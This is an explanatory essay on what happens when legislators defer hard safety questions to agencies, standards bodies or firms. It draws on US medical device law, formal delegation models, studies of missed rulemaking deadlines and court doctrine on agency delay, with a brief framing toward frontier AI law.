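# What happens when legislators leave hard safety questions to later rule-makers, and what it means for frontier AI

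## What is deferred, to whom, and how the outcome can be judged

Deferral, in lawmaking, is a legislature's choice to leave a question open in a statute and name someone else to answer it later. Safety laws depend on it heavily because legislators can agree that a chemical or a machine should be safe long before they can agree on the tests and limits that would make it so. They pass the law and leave an agency or a technical committee to set those tests and limits. Recent laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, do the same. The later rule may rest on better knowledge than the legislators had. But the industry may also have skewed it in its own favor, or it may arrive years late or never.

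American medical device law is a clear example. In the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, the U.S. Congress decided that the riskiest devices (class III, which includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves) should go through premarket approval, in which the maker must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective. For the many such devices already on sale, Congress wrote that the responsible Secretary "shall by regulation" require approval, but set no deadline. Until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a regulation for a given type of device, makers could use a lighter review and show only that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 1990 Congress gave FDA until December 1, 1995 to decide which of the remaining types belonged in class III. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits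 agencies for Congress, found at least 20 types still eligible for the lighter review. FDA's list of its decisions, *515 Project Status*, continues to 2019.

Congress expected the regulation to come from rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency writes binding rules under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. The 1995 date was a statutory deadline, a date by which the law requires the agency to act. Congress can back such a deadline with a hammer clause, a rule of its own that takes effect if the agency misses the date. Without a deadline, American agencies must still act "within a reasonable time", but courts step in only if the delay is egregious, according to *Agency Delay*, a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service. The lighter review was an interim default, which sets what people may and may not do while the deferred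 rule does not exist.

Interim defaults get less attention than deadlines but may well matter more, because they determine who benefits from delay. The 1976 law had two. The maker of an old type of device gained from delay, since it could stay under the lighter review until FDA acted. A new device with no equivalent on the market automatically went into class III, and its maker could not sell it until FDA approved it or moved it to a lower class.

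### Who gets the question

The usual recipients are an agency, a standards body and the regulated firms themselves. The 1976 law made room for all of them.

An American agency starts by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the text, and it then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its answers to the comments, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, and a court can later strike a rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. The process takes one to two years on average. One rule under the 1976 clause took just over a year, from a proposal in September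 1995 to a final text in September 1996 (FDA, 1996). The procedure leaves a record, so outsiders can compare the draft with the final text and see who asked for the changes. Congress can also prescribe a simpler procedure. Since 2012 FDA has settled the old device types by administrative order, although the U.S. Code still requires a published proposal, a meeting of an expert panel and a round of comments.

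A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical specifications by consensus. The device law gave such bodies a modest role by letting FDA invite outsiders to offer an existing standard or develop a new one. The European Union relies on them much more and has built a large part of its product law around them. Legislators write essential requirements in broad terms, and the European Commission asks one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a standard that supplies the detail. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect, and a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the product as satisfying the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

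Manufacturers don't have to use a harmonised standard and can prove compliance another way. But the European Commission has also described these standards as part of EU law, and the business federation BusinessEurope (2025) complains that when a standard is missing, manufacturers fall back on alternatives that are often costly. Late standards therefore tend to hurt firms in this system, at least while the law's general requirements apply, whereas delay under the device law spared them. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, also warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

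Legislators can also leave the question to the firms. Under the 1976 law, a company could propose its own "product development protocol", a plan for testing its device. FDA would send a suitable plan to an expert panel and had 120 days to approve or reject it. The company then ran the tests and filed a notice of completion, which FDA had 90 days to accept or refuse. If FDA accepted the notice, the device counted as approved. A law can instead drop both agency reviews and require only that each firm write a plan and follow it. Each firm then answers the deferred question for itself, and nobody outside the firm has to agree with its answer.

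### Four outcomes and their signs

The case for deferral is that later rule-makers will know more. Under the 1976 law, part of the legal test for class III was that "insufficient information exists" to show that lesser controls would be enough. A rule is better informed if it draws on evidence the legislators lacked and would have come out differently without it. This shows up as a change in the text, or a departure from the interim default, that can be traced to evidence that arrived after the statute passed. In 2016, for instance, FDA kept two kinds of metal-on-metal hip joint in class III and moved five other old device types to a lower class. This suggests learning, since Congress could hardly have sorted the devices that way in 1976. But it is weaker evidence for deferral than it seems, because forty years of experience with hip joints would have accumulated no matter who was responsible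 for the decision, and Congress could have used that experience to amend the law. A large number of public comments is even weaker evidence, since an agency can collect thousands of them and change nothing.

**Capture** occurs when a regulated industry, by its own action, steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which sets a demanding standard for alleging it. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

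Industry support for a rule does not meet that standard for showing capture. The firms may have benefited from a mistake or from luck, or the rule may be right. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss give an example of evidence that people overread. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission regulating the railroads would come to share their view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture. Complaints from the people involved are not much better evidence. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at FDA,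 found that interest groups tended to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed. That works where the legislature stated a goal, as it did in 1976 when it said that old class III devices should eventually require full approval. But it works badly for the questions the legislature left open, which are usually the ones in dispute. Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still does better with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it wholesale. People who allege capture usually do not specify which kind they mean, though the remedies are quite different.

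**Delay** is easy to see when a statute sets a deadline. Congress sets none for the vast majority of federal regulations, and then the best benchmark is a rough one, the one to two years that an average rulemaking takes. The cause of a delay is harder to determine. The Congressional Research Service lists capture, administrative error, misplaced priorities and mismanagement among the possible causes, but it also notes that gathering evidence and weighing competing interests takes time, and that too tight a deadline can produce a worse rule. The agency's activity during the delay helps to distinguish these causes. Careful work leaves traces such as requests for data, panel meetings and drafts, so if there are none, care is an unlikely explanation. Capture can also take the form of delay. If the interim default suits the industry, its lobbyists need only slow the agency down, which leaves no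 biased rule for anyone to inspect.

A deferred question is **abandoned** when it never gets an answer, or when the answer lapses without anyone announcing a decision to drop it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, a presidential commission recommended changes to how the Department of the Interior applies environmental review to offshore drilling. The department opened a review of its procedures in October 2011 and then took no further action. More than six years later, a court held that it could not compel the department to act. An open decision not to regulate is not abandonment. Under the 1976 device law, the Secretary could drop a proposed rule, but had to publish the reasons and, unless the device was banned, start a proceeding to reclassify it.

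A long delay is very hard to tell from abandonment until it ends. When FDA gave GAO no time frame for the remaining device types, the consumer group Public Citizen concluded that the matter was "firmly ensconced on the back burner". That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but in late 2009 FDA began a programme to clear the backlog, which took another decade.

### The missing comparison

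We can't directly judge whether deferral helped or hurt, because we never see the rule the legislature would have written itself. Comparing deferred questions with those settled in the statute is a poor substitute, because legislatures tend to defer the hardest questions. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staffers about how they draft laws. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, 99% gave the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity in statutes, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% the wish to delegate to agencies.

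Comparing the rules a legislature writes itself with those it defers to an agency can mislead about whether deferral helped. Suppose a legislature would write a rule worth 8 out of 10 on an easy question and 4 on a hard one, and an agency would write one worth 6 on the hard question. If the legislature keeps the easy question and defers the hard one, an observer sees an 8 in the statute and a 6 from the agency, and concludes that deferral made the rule worse. But the legislature would have managed only a 4 on the hard question, so deferral improved that rule by two points.

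The survey also suggests that a question can be hard because it is technically complex or because legislators disagree about how much safety is worth. More evidence can help with technical complexity, but a disagreement about values passes to the agency along with the question, and waiting may not resolve it. When legislators defer because of such a disagreement, the realistic alternative may have been no law at all, so even a late and weakened rule could be an improvement.

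No kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Formal models, which rest on assumptions about what legislators, agencies and firms each know and want, can show when deferral ought to help, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical studies of many rules can show how often agencies miss their deadlines, but they provide little evidence on whether the late rules were any good, because quality is much harder to measure than delay. Researchers who compare drafts, comments and final texts can establish whose requests an agency granted, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agency was right to grant them.

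Case histories show motives and the order of events, which any serious claim of regulatory capture needs, but writers pick the cases that went wrong. For example, they write about the 26 regulations that FDA still had to settle in 2009, though the agency had started with more than 170 of the old device types, according to its *515 Program Initiative*.

The closest available comparison is a law whose terms changed while the agency and the subject stayed the same, as when Congress adds a deadline or reverses an interim default. But legislators usually change the terms because something has gone wrong, and the new attention might have produced a rule even without the new terms. The AI laws now taking effect are the most relevant to frontier AI, but they are so recent that it is often too early to tell whether a missing rule is late or will never come.

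## What formal theory predicts about deferral

In formal models of deferral, a legislature weighs two risks. If it writes a rule itself, it may get the facts wrong. If it leaves the rule to an agency, the agency will know more but may want something different. Political scientists call this choice delegation, and Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) is a standard treatment of it. A simplified version of the book's model takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

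### A fixed rule against an informed agency

Suppose a legislature wants to control a hazard. Its ideal outcome is 0, positive outcomes mean too much risk, and negative outcomes mean needless strictness. The outcome is the policy in the rule plus a shock, which represents whatever nobody knows when the law passes, such as how toxic a chemical will prove. The shock is zero on average, and its variance V (the average of its square) measures the legislature's uncertainty. The legislature's loss is the square of the outcome, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1.

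If the legislature writes the rule itself, its best policy is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and the legislature's expected loss is V. If it defers, the agency learns the shock before choosing a policy, but the agency wants an outcome of a. It sets the policy at a minus the shock, so the outcome is exactly a and the legislature's loss is a². Deferral is therefore better for the legislature when a² is less than V.

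If V = 4 and a = 1, the legislature's loss is 4 under the fixed statute and 1 under deferral, so it should defer. If the industry then captures the agency and a rises to 3, the loss from deferral becomes 9. The legislature would now do better with its own uninformed rule, even though the agency knows as much as it did before.

Most models in this literature share the two predictions in that inequality. According to Gersen's survey *Designing Agencies* (2011), legislators should grant more discretion as their uncertainty grows relative to the agency's, and less as the agency's aims move away from theirs. The second prediction is called the ally principle.

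A legislature can also defer within limits. Suppose the shock is either +2 or −2 with equal odds, which again makes V equal to 4. The agency with a = 1 would set policy at −1 when the shock is +2, and at 3 when it is −2. If the statute forbids any policy above 2, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.5, because the limit binds only when the agency would have been too lax. A ceiling of 0 would raise the average loss to 2.5, because the agency could no longer relax the rule when the hazard is mild. A limit can therefore improve on open deferral even with a friendly agency, but a badly placed one stops the agency from using what it knows. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators look for this balance and rarely hand over authority without constraints.

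The model assumes, generously, that a legislature writing its own rule would aim at 0. The opening case in *Delegating Powers* suggests otherwise. After a wave of military base closings following the Vietnam War, Congress in 1976 required a full environmental impact statement before any further closing, and no bases closed for a dozen years as members protected one another's bases. In 1988 Congress created a twelve-member commission to recommend which bases to close, and it listed 86. The defense secretary and Congress could only accept or reject the list as a whole, and it took effect unless Congress voted it down. Congress deferred partly for expertise, but Epstein and O'Halloran also stress that members could not trust their own bargaining to spread the losses from closings fairly. If such bargaining would push a statute's policy to 2, the fixed statute produces a loss of 8 in the model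 (4 from the bias and 4 from the shock), so even an agency with a = 2.5, which produces a loss of 6.25, is better.

### When the agency may not act

The standard model also assumes that the agency writes the rule. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) drops that assumption and treats delay as a conflict between the coalition that passed the law and the agency that must carry it out. The extension below is only an illustration, not part of Epstein and O'Halloran's model, but it shows how much this assumption can matter.

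Suppose the agency acts with probability q. If it doesn't, policy stays at s = 3, the lax position from before the law. The legislature's loss is then 9 from the lax policy plus 4 from the shock, or 13. With a = 1, the expected loss from deferral is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 13, which is below the fixed statute's 4 only if q exceeds 0.75. A legislature that thinks a loyal and expert agency has a 70% chance of acting should therefore write the fixed statute itself.

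If only the interim default changes, so that the statute's own policy of 0 applies until the agency acts, failure produces a loss of 4, the same as never deferring. The expected loss is then 4 − 3q, so deferring is better than not deferring for any q above zero. The interim rule does not protect against capture, though. With a = 3, the loss is 9 if the agency succeeds and 4 if it fails, so the legislature is better off if the agency never finishes.

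The default probably changes q as well, because the agency also cares what happens if it does nothing. With the same numbers, an agency with a = 1 has a loss of 8 when the old lax policy continues and only 5 when the statute's sensible interim policy applies. If the effort of writing the rule is equivalent to a loss of 6, the agency will act under the lax default but not under the sensible one. A hammer clause set at −3, much stricter than anybody wants, would give the agency a loss of 20 and so by far the strongest reason to act. But if the agency still misses the date, the legislature's loss is again 13. Legislators choosing an interim default therefore face a tradeoff between protection during the wait and pressure on the agency to act.

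### Rival accounts of why legislators defer

In the model, legislators defer questions to obtain expertise. Other theories give less flattering or more practical reasons, and when legislators defer for those reasons, the question may not go to anyone who can answer it better.

Some legislatures leave questions to agencies because they can't write detailed law themselves. Huber and Shipan's *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process* (2002) starts, like Epstein and O'Halloran's work, from the idea that conflict with bureaucrats gives politicians a reason to write detailed statutes. The theory also considers the legislature's capacity to write such statutes, disagreement between its two chambers, and its other means of influencing an agency later. American states differ widely on these points, so in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*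 (2002) Huber and Shipan tested the theory on every state law enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Gersen, they found that legislatures that could veto an agency's rule afterwards tended to write less detailed statutes.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the same legislature writes in detail when it wants to. *Legislating for Litigation*, an analysis of significant federal regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, found that Congress wrote about twice as much detail into the parts of a statute that relied heavily on private lawsuits for enforcement, and gave those parts more than twice as much attention in hearings. So at least some of the vagueness elsewhere came from Congress's decisions about where to put its effort. Capacity also fits within the basic model, where it determines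 V. A legislature that hired enough experts to bring V down from 4 to 0.5 would no longer gain by deferring to the agency with a = 1.

A more cynical account is that legislators defer to shift blame. *Subdelegating Powers*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, traces the idea to the political scientist Morris Fiorina. Legislators can take credit for passing a safety law, then blame the agency that wrote the rule for its costs. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote as a critic of delegation, objects that this cuts the link between a legislator's vote and the law people have to obey. Suppose that voters in the model hold legislators fully responsible for a bad statute but only partly responsible for a bad agency rule. Legislators will then defer even to the captured agency, whose rule gives the public a loss of 9, compared with 4 under the statute, as long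 as they expect to bear less than 4/9 of the blame for the rule.

Lavertu (2013) found that significant federal statutes from 1947 to 1992 delegated less on issues that get more public attention. By one measure, laws on low-attention issues had 48% more delegating provisions than laws on high-attention issues. This counts heavily against the simple theory that legislators defer mainly to avoid blame, which predicts the most deferral on the issues voters watch most closely. A subtler version can still hold, because legislators who defer give up credit as well as blame, and the credit is largest on popular issues. When Congress raised Social Security pensions in 1973, for example, it wrote the 11 percent figure into the law itself. Hard safety questions tend to offer little credit and a good deal of blame, so blame-shifting is most plausible there.

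Theories of capture attribute the problem to what industry wants. The economist George Stigler argued that politicians create regulation to serve particular constituents, and increase protection until the political damage to themselves from adding more would equal its value to the beneficiaries. On this view, the agency is captured from the start because legislators chose its bias along with its powers. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued instead that Congress gave the early commissions clear mandates, but later mandates became so open-ended that agencies ended up answering to whichever organised groups pressed them hardest.

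Lowi's account suggests that a more specific statute would help. If Stigler is right, it may not, because the industry can lobby the legislators who write the specifics as effectively as it can lobby the agency. The history of American tariffs supports Stigler. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set its rates in detail, but according to the legal scholars Farber and Frickey, whom Epstein and O'Halloran cite, Congress left much of the work on the numbers to the industries themselves. Four years later Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half, and trade barriers fell sharply. Industry did better under the detailed statute than under the deferral, so keeping a question in the statute does not always keep it away from lobbyists. This is only one case, however, and a president with a national electorate is in a different position from an agency that deals with one industry all day.

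A legislature may be unable to overrule a captured agency. Suppose that, on a policy scale, the House wants 0, the Senate 1 and the president 2, and they agree on a law aimed at 1. An agency that wants 3 can safely issue a rule at 2, since the president will veto any attempt to move it back. Political scientists call this shift bureaucratic drift. Legislators may also fail to notice that an agency has strayed, because they often rely on affected groups to complain. Gersen points out that this works only if those groups want roughly what the legislators want, and an industry that likes a rule has no reason to complain about it.

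### The value of waiting

The best argument for a slow answer is that a regulator can learn while it waits. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer 2009) models a regulator, such as a drug agency, that receives evidence about a product's quality and harms over time. The regulator treats approval as irreversible, or reversible only at a significant loss. It therefore approves the product only when the expected benefit exceeds both the expected danger and the value of waiting for more evidence.

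Their formula for the regulator's remaining uncertainty about quality after time t is 1 / (1/S + t/N), where S is the initial variance and N is the noise in the evidence. If both are 4 and t is in years, the variance falls to 2 after one year, 1 after three years and 0.5 after seven. The first year of waiting removes half of the initial uncertainty and years four to seven together remove only an eighth, so the formula supports a short delay much better than a long one.

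Whether even the short delay is worthwhile depends on which policy applies in the meantime. Suppose an agency wants exactly what the legislature wants and can write its rule only once. If it acts now, the loss is 4 a year. If it waits a year under the old lax policy, the loss is 13 that year and 2 a year afterwards. Waiting adds 9 to the first year's loss and then reduces the loss by 2 a year, so the public needs four and a half years of the better rule to break even. If the statute's own policy applies during the wait, that year's loss is 4, the same as if the agency had acted at once, so waiting brings the better rule at no extra loss. If the agency can easily revise its rule, most of the case for waiting disappears, because it can act now and correct the rule when the evidence comes in.

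The argument also assumes that evidence turns up by itself, but somebody has to gather it, and an agency may not make the effort. Gersen describes a model by Bendor and Meirowitz in which this partly reverses the ally principle. Politicians may do better with an agency that disagrees with them, because it is more willing to do the work of becoming expert. In another model in the survey, agencies invest in information mainly when they are close to indifferent between two courses of action, since a new fact could then change the decision. An agency that has already made up its mind, or that expects a court or a minister to overrule it, may wait for years and learn very little.

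### What a deadline buys

Legislators who suspect that kind of waiting can set a deadline. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) explain the appeal in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. Congress defers because it can't specify the content of a good rule, and trying would waste the expertise it was deferring to. But it can control when the agency acts without knowing anything about the substance. If agencies can shirk more easily by delaying than by writing a poor rule, there will be too much delay without deadlines.

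An agency with a fixed staff meets a deadline by taking people off work that has none, so a faster rule on one hazard can mean a slower rule on another. Gersen and O'Connell add that the hurried decision may be worse and that the agency may skip steps such as public comment, especially if courts excuse the omission. In the learning example above, a deadline that moves the decision from the third year to the first doubles the uncertainty remaining when the agency decides.

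Carpenter and Grimmer's model makes the trade-off even less predictable. They represent a deadline as a bonus for deciding in time. A larger bonus shortens the average review but makes the regulator more likely to approve something it should have rejected, and this error rate can rise exponentially with the size of the bonus. Deadlines can also make review times more variable, even as they shorten the average, because a regulator that misses the deadline loses the bonus and no longer has a reason to hurry. Carpenter and Grimmer acknowledge that their model doesn't include a legislature that learns and adjusts the deadline in response, but they doubt that politicians could anticipate such complicated effects.

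### Predictions that data can test

Formal theory predicts that legislators will defer more on technically uncertain subjects and less when they distrust the executive. In the 257 important postwar laws that Epstein and O'Halloran examined, bills from the House Armed Services Committee delegated the largest share of their provisions, while bills from the tax, budget and rules committees delegated among the smallest. This fits the prediction about technical uncertainty reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the agencies wrote good rules.

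The predictions about timing bear more directly on safety. If interim defaults matter as much as the arithmetic suggests, theory predicts that rules will come latest where the status quo suits the regulated firms, and faster when a legislature reverses the default. Consistent with this, the Congressional Research Service reports that a statutory penalty for missing a deadline usually makes lawsuits against the agency unnecessary. Theory also predicts that deadlines will produce earlier rules, a cluster of decisions just before the date, more mistakes discovered later, and slower progress on the agency's other work. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, a study of healthcare and homeland security rules, found that deadlines reduced agencies' ability and incentive to do good economic analysis, which fits one part of that pattern.

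We would expect an agency that is learning to change a rule in whichever direction the new evidence points, and a captured agency to change it towards what firms request, whatever the evidence shows. Learning and capture are hard to tell apart when the firms supplied the evidence, because the agency may have been learning and giving way at the same time.

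## Statistical studies of missed deadlines and unwritten rules

American agencies often fail to write rules that Congress has ordered them to write. In *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016), Yackee and Yackee followed 390 statutes that gave the Department of the Interior new rulemaking powers between 1947 and 1987 and found that only 41% led to even one final rule. The department is a reasonable one to study because its agencies handle subjects as varied as mining, national parks, endangered species and tribal affairs.

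### From statute to rule

An agency has to cite its legal authority when it proposes a rule, so Yackee and Yackee could start from each statute and search for any proposal that cited it by the end of 1990, and then for a final rule. This method can reveal rules that an agency never began, which the agency's list of its own work may omit.

The 41% figure is less bad than it sounds, because 318 of the 390 statutes only permitted rules, typically with the word "may", and an agency that doesn't use that permission hasn't disobeyed Congress. The other 72 statutes ordered a rule, with wording such as "shall issue". Of these, 45 (63%) led to a final rule, compared with 36% of the permissive ones. More than a third of the statutes that ordered a rule therefore led to no final rule.

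Most of the missing rules do not seem to have been merely delayed. When a statute did lead to a draft, the median wait was 19 months. When the researchers counted only statutes passed by 1980, which gave the department about ten years or more to respond, the share of orders that led to a final rule rose only from 63% to 67%. The department left some orders unanswered for 20 years or more, and this study comes closer than any other described here to measuring abandonment.

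The 63% figure could still be off in either direction. Yackee and Yackee counted a statute as answered if any final rule cited it, even if the statute contained several orders and the rule dealt with only one or none. This overstates the department's compliance. But the figure could also be too low, because about 6% of proposals cited no authority and the count leaves out rules made through trial-like hearings, which Yackee and Yackee think were rare. They did not try to judge whether the rules were good or did what Congress wanted.

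The wording of the statute seems to matter a good deal. After allowing for other differences between the statutes, Yackee and Yackee estimated that an order raised the chance of a final rule from about 38% to 56%. A deadline appeared to have a similar effect, raising the chance from 39% to 60% in one version of the analysis. That result is much less certain, because only 27 of the statutes had a deadline and the estimate met only the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. In the simplest version of the analysis, it missed even that threshold. None of the statutes had a hammer clause.

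The department may have left so many orders unanswered because it lacked the staff, but it kept issuing rules that Congress had merely permitted while the backlog of mandatory ones grew. This suggests that officials were choosing what to work on, although some of the optional rules may have been quick or urgent. Workload probably mattered too, since a statute was less likely to lead to a rule if it passed in a year when the department was proposing many others. Officials may also have disliked the policy. Or the members of Congress who ordered the rule may have been replaced by members who didn't want it, in which case the department was acting as the current Congress wished when it ignored the earlier order.

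### How often agencies meet their deadlines

Studies of the whole federal government mostly rely on the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are preparing. O'Connell (2007) turned the lists from 1983 to 2003 into a dataset, and later researchers have used the Agenda to study deadlines.

Gersen and O'Connell set out why deadlines are appealing in theory and used data of this kind to test their effect. They found that deadlines generally make agencies act faster, but only modestly. Fewer than 10% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and a handful of agencies faced most of those deadlines.

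Their data also support their worry about skipped steps. Agencies under deadlines were more likely to use interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. An agency can still revise an interim rule, but by then firms have started to comply and the agency no longer faces a deadline. When a deadline leads an agency to skip comments on the draft, the agency therefore loses one of its main ways to learn.

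Deadlines may also weaken economic analysis outside healthcare and homeland security. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* describes a study in which Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of economic analyses for Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. The analyses were better when the agency had more time to prepare a rule and the White House had more time to review it. McLaughlin and Ellig, whose work Porat also reviews, found that the White House spent less time on rules with deadlines. These findings don't prove that hurried rules are worse, because an agency can make a sound decision even if its economic analysis is thin.

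Statutory deadlines may help agencies finish rules more than they help them finish on time. In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (2014), Lavertu and Yackee examined federal rules proposed over a ten-year period. When a proposal had a statutory deadline, agencies were more likely to set a target date for it and to finalise it. But the deadlines also led agencies to set overly optimistic targets, which they missed more often.

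The most widely quoted count of missed deadlines is Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Atherley collected 4,320 statutory deadlines from the Unified Agenda for 1995 to 2014. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684 he had enough information to judge, and missed about 1,400. The share met was slightly lower, at 46%, when he counted only direct orders in legislation and left out periodic reviews and procedural time limits.

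Missing data are a serious problem for this count. Atherley had to drop more than a third of the deadlines, mostly because the agency had not reported a clear action or usable dates. He also dropped deadlines when he could tell that a lawsuit had caused the delay or that Congress had approved it. The agencies themselves supplied the remaining dates. Nou and Stiglitz explain in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* that the Agenda is supposed to let political actors monitor rules in preparation, so an agency that wants less attention has a reason to report less. An agency that never starts on a rule may not list it at all. Atherley gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the records were vague, and he counted interim final rules as meeting deadlines for final ones. These choices probably make the agencies look better than they were, although nobody knows how they did on the deadlines he dropped.

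His measure also treats a rule that was one day late the same as a rule that never appeared, so a 47% success rate shows that statutory dates are unreliable but very little about how long the public waited. Congress is to blame for some of the lateness, because it often demands a finished rule within two years, when going from proposal to final text alone usually takes one to two years.

The changes over time are more informative than the average. In 2000 agencies faced 188 deadlines and met more than 70% of them. In 2011 they faced 180 and met less than 35%. Many of the later deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which required many complex new rules on very ambitious schedules. Atherley explains the bad years this way, and that seems right. If so, an average that includes many routine rules will overstate how often agencies meet deadlines on hard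 questions under a new law.

Agencies also differ widely. EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines overall and Interior met 63%, while the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met around 40%. Interior was one of the more punctual departments in this period. If that was also true in earlier decades, Yackee and Yackee's figures may make the government as a whole look better than it was.

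Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, study missed deadlines from the point of view of agency managers. They examined whether and when agencies issued each unique rule with a statutory deadline that appeared in the Unified Agenda between 1995 and 2012. (The journal retracted the first published version because it had printed the wrong manuscript, so readers should use the corrected one.) They describe managers as having more mandates than they can carry out at once and having to decide which are politically feasible and within the agency's capacity. Managers consider the election calendar as well as the statutory deadline, and agencies often missed the deadline but still finished before the next major election. Raw counts of missed deadlines therefore make agencies look more disobedient than they were, because the politicians in office when the deadline passed often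 did get their rule.

### Has rulemaking become too slow?

Some legal scholars argue that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies regulate slowly or give up. Thomas McGarity and Richard Pierce developed this "ossification" thesis in the 1990s. Its proponents point especially to White House review and to "hard look" review, in which judges closely examine an agency's reasoning and evidence. If they are right, an agency may be too slow to answer a question that the legislature defers to it, even if it is willing to.

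Safety regulation provides some of the best evidence for the thesis. GAO reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard over the previous three decades. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Officials and experts told GAO that the causes included procedural requirements, demanding judicial review and shifting priorities.

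But one of OSHA's slowest cases suggests that procedure was only part of the problem. In July 1993 a union and Public Citizen petitioned the agency for stricter limits on hexavalent chromium, a compound used in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings that is dangerous to inhale. OSHA began a rulemaking but made little progress. The petitioners sued in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002, this time with another union, and a court ordered the agency to proceed. The resulting timetable required OSHA to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by the end of February 2006. It met both dates, as Atherley recounts. The agency still had to consult the public and prepare for judicial review, but this took a little over three years. The nine years of delay before that were mostly due to OSHA not making the rule a priority.

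The broader data also give the thesis little support. In earlier work covering 1983 to 2006, Yackee and Yackee found little evidence of ossification. From 1947 to 1990, about 80% of the Interior Department's proposals became final rules, and from the late 1950s onwards the department issued between 39 and 121 final rules a year. Agencies also left orders from Congress unanswered at much the same rate under statutes passed by 1980, before ossification had supposedly become a serious problem.

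Yackee and Yackee also make a less convincing argument. They suggest that if procedure were the obstacle, rules should fail mainly between the proposal and the final text, but statutes that produced no final rule had usually produced no proposal either. Yet an agency that expects years of litigation may decide not to propose anything. Counting rules can also miss the effect of procedure, because Interior's total includes routine rules, such as those that set hunting seasons, and a steady flow of these could hide a complete halt on harder subjects. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that procedure has slowed rulemaking in general, but it leaves open whether procedure slows the most contested technical rules, which are the ones at issue in most safety laws.

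Agencies may also delay on purpose. Potter, a political scientist who has studied what she calls "slow-rolling" and "fast-tracking", treats timing as one of several procedural tools that bureaucrats can use strategically. An agency might hold back a rule while its opponents are in power and issue it quickly when its allies return. Simplifying the procedure would not reduce this kind of delay, and might even make it easier for the agency to choose when to issue the rule.

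### What a court can do

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking, requires courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". But the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. A statute that only permits an agency to make rules doesn't meet this test, so nobody could have used the Act to force the department to act on most of the 318 permissive statutes in Yackee and Yackee's data.

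People can still petition an agency to use a permissive power and challenge its reasons if it refuses. Massachusetts and other states challenged EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and won in the Supreme Court in 2007. But the Court only required EPA to reconsider on grounds that the statute allowed, not to issue a rule.

When Congress orders a rule without setting a deadline, courts usually judge the delay with a balancing test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, known as TRAC, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The time an agency takes must satisfy a "rule of reason", and any timetable in the statute can help define what is reasonable. Judges tolerate less delay when human health is at stake than when the regulation is economic. They also consider who is harmed by the delay and how badly, and what other work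 the agency would have to put off to act sooner. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted in bad faith.

Courts often decide these cases by considering how an order would affect the agency's other work. In 1991 the same court heard a complaint from Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, that FDA had exceeded the statute's 180-day limit for acting on its applications. The judges agreed that FDA was late but refused to order it to act, because an order would have moved Barr's applications ahead of others without increasing the number of drugs reviewed.

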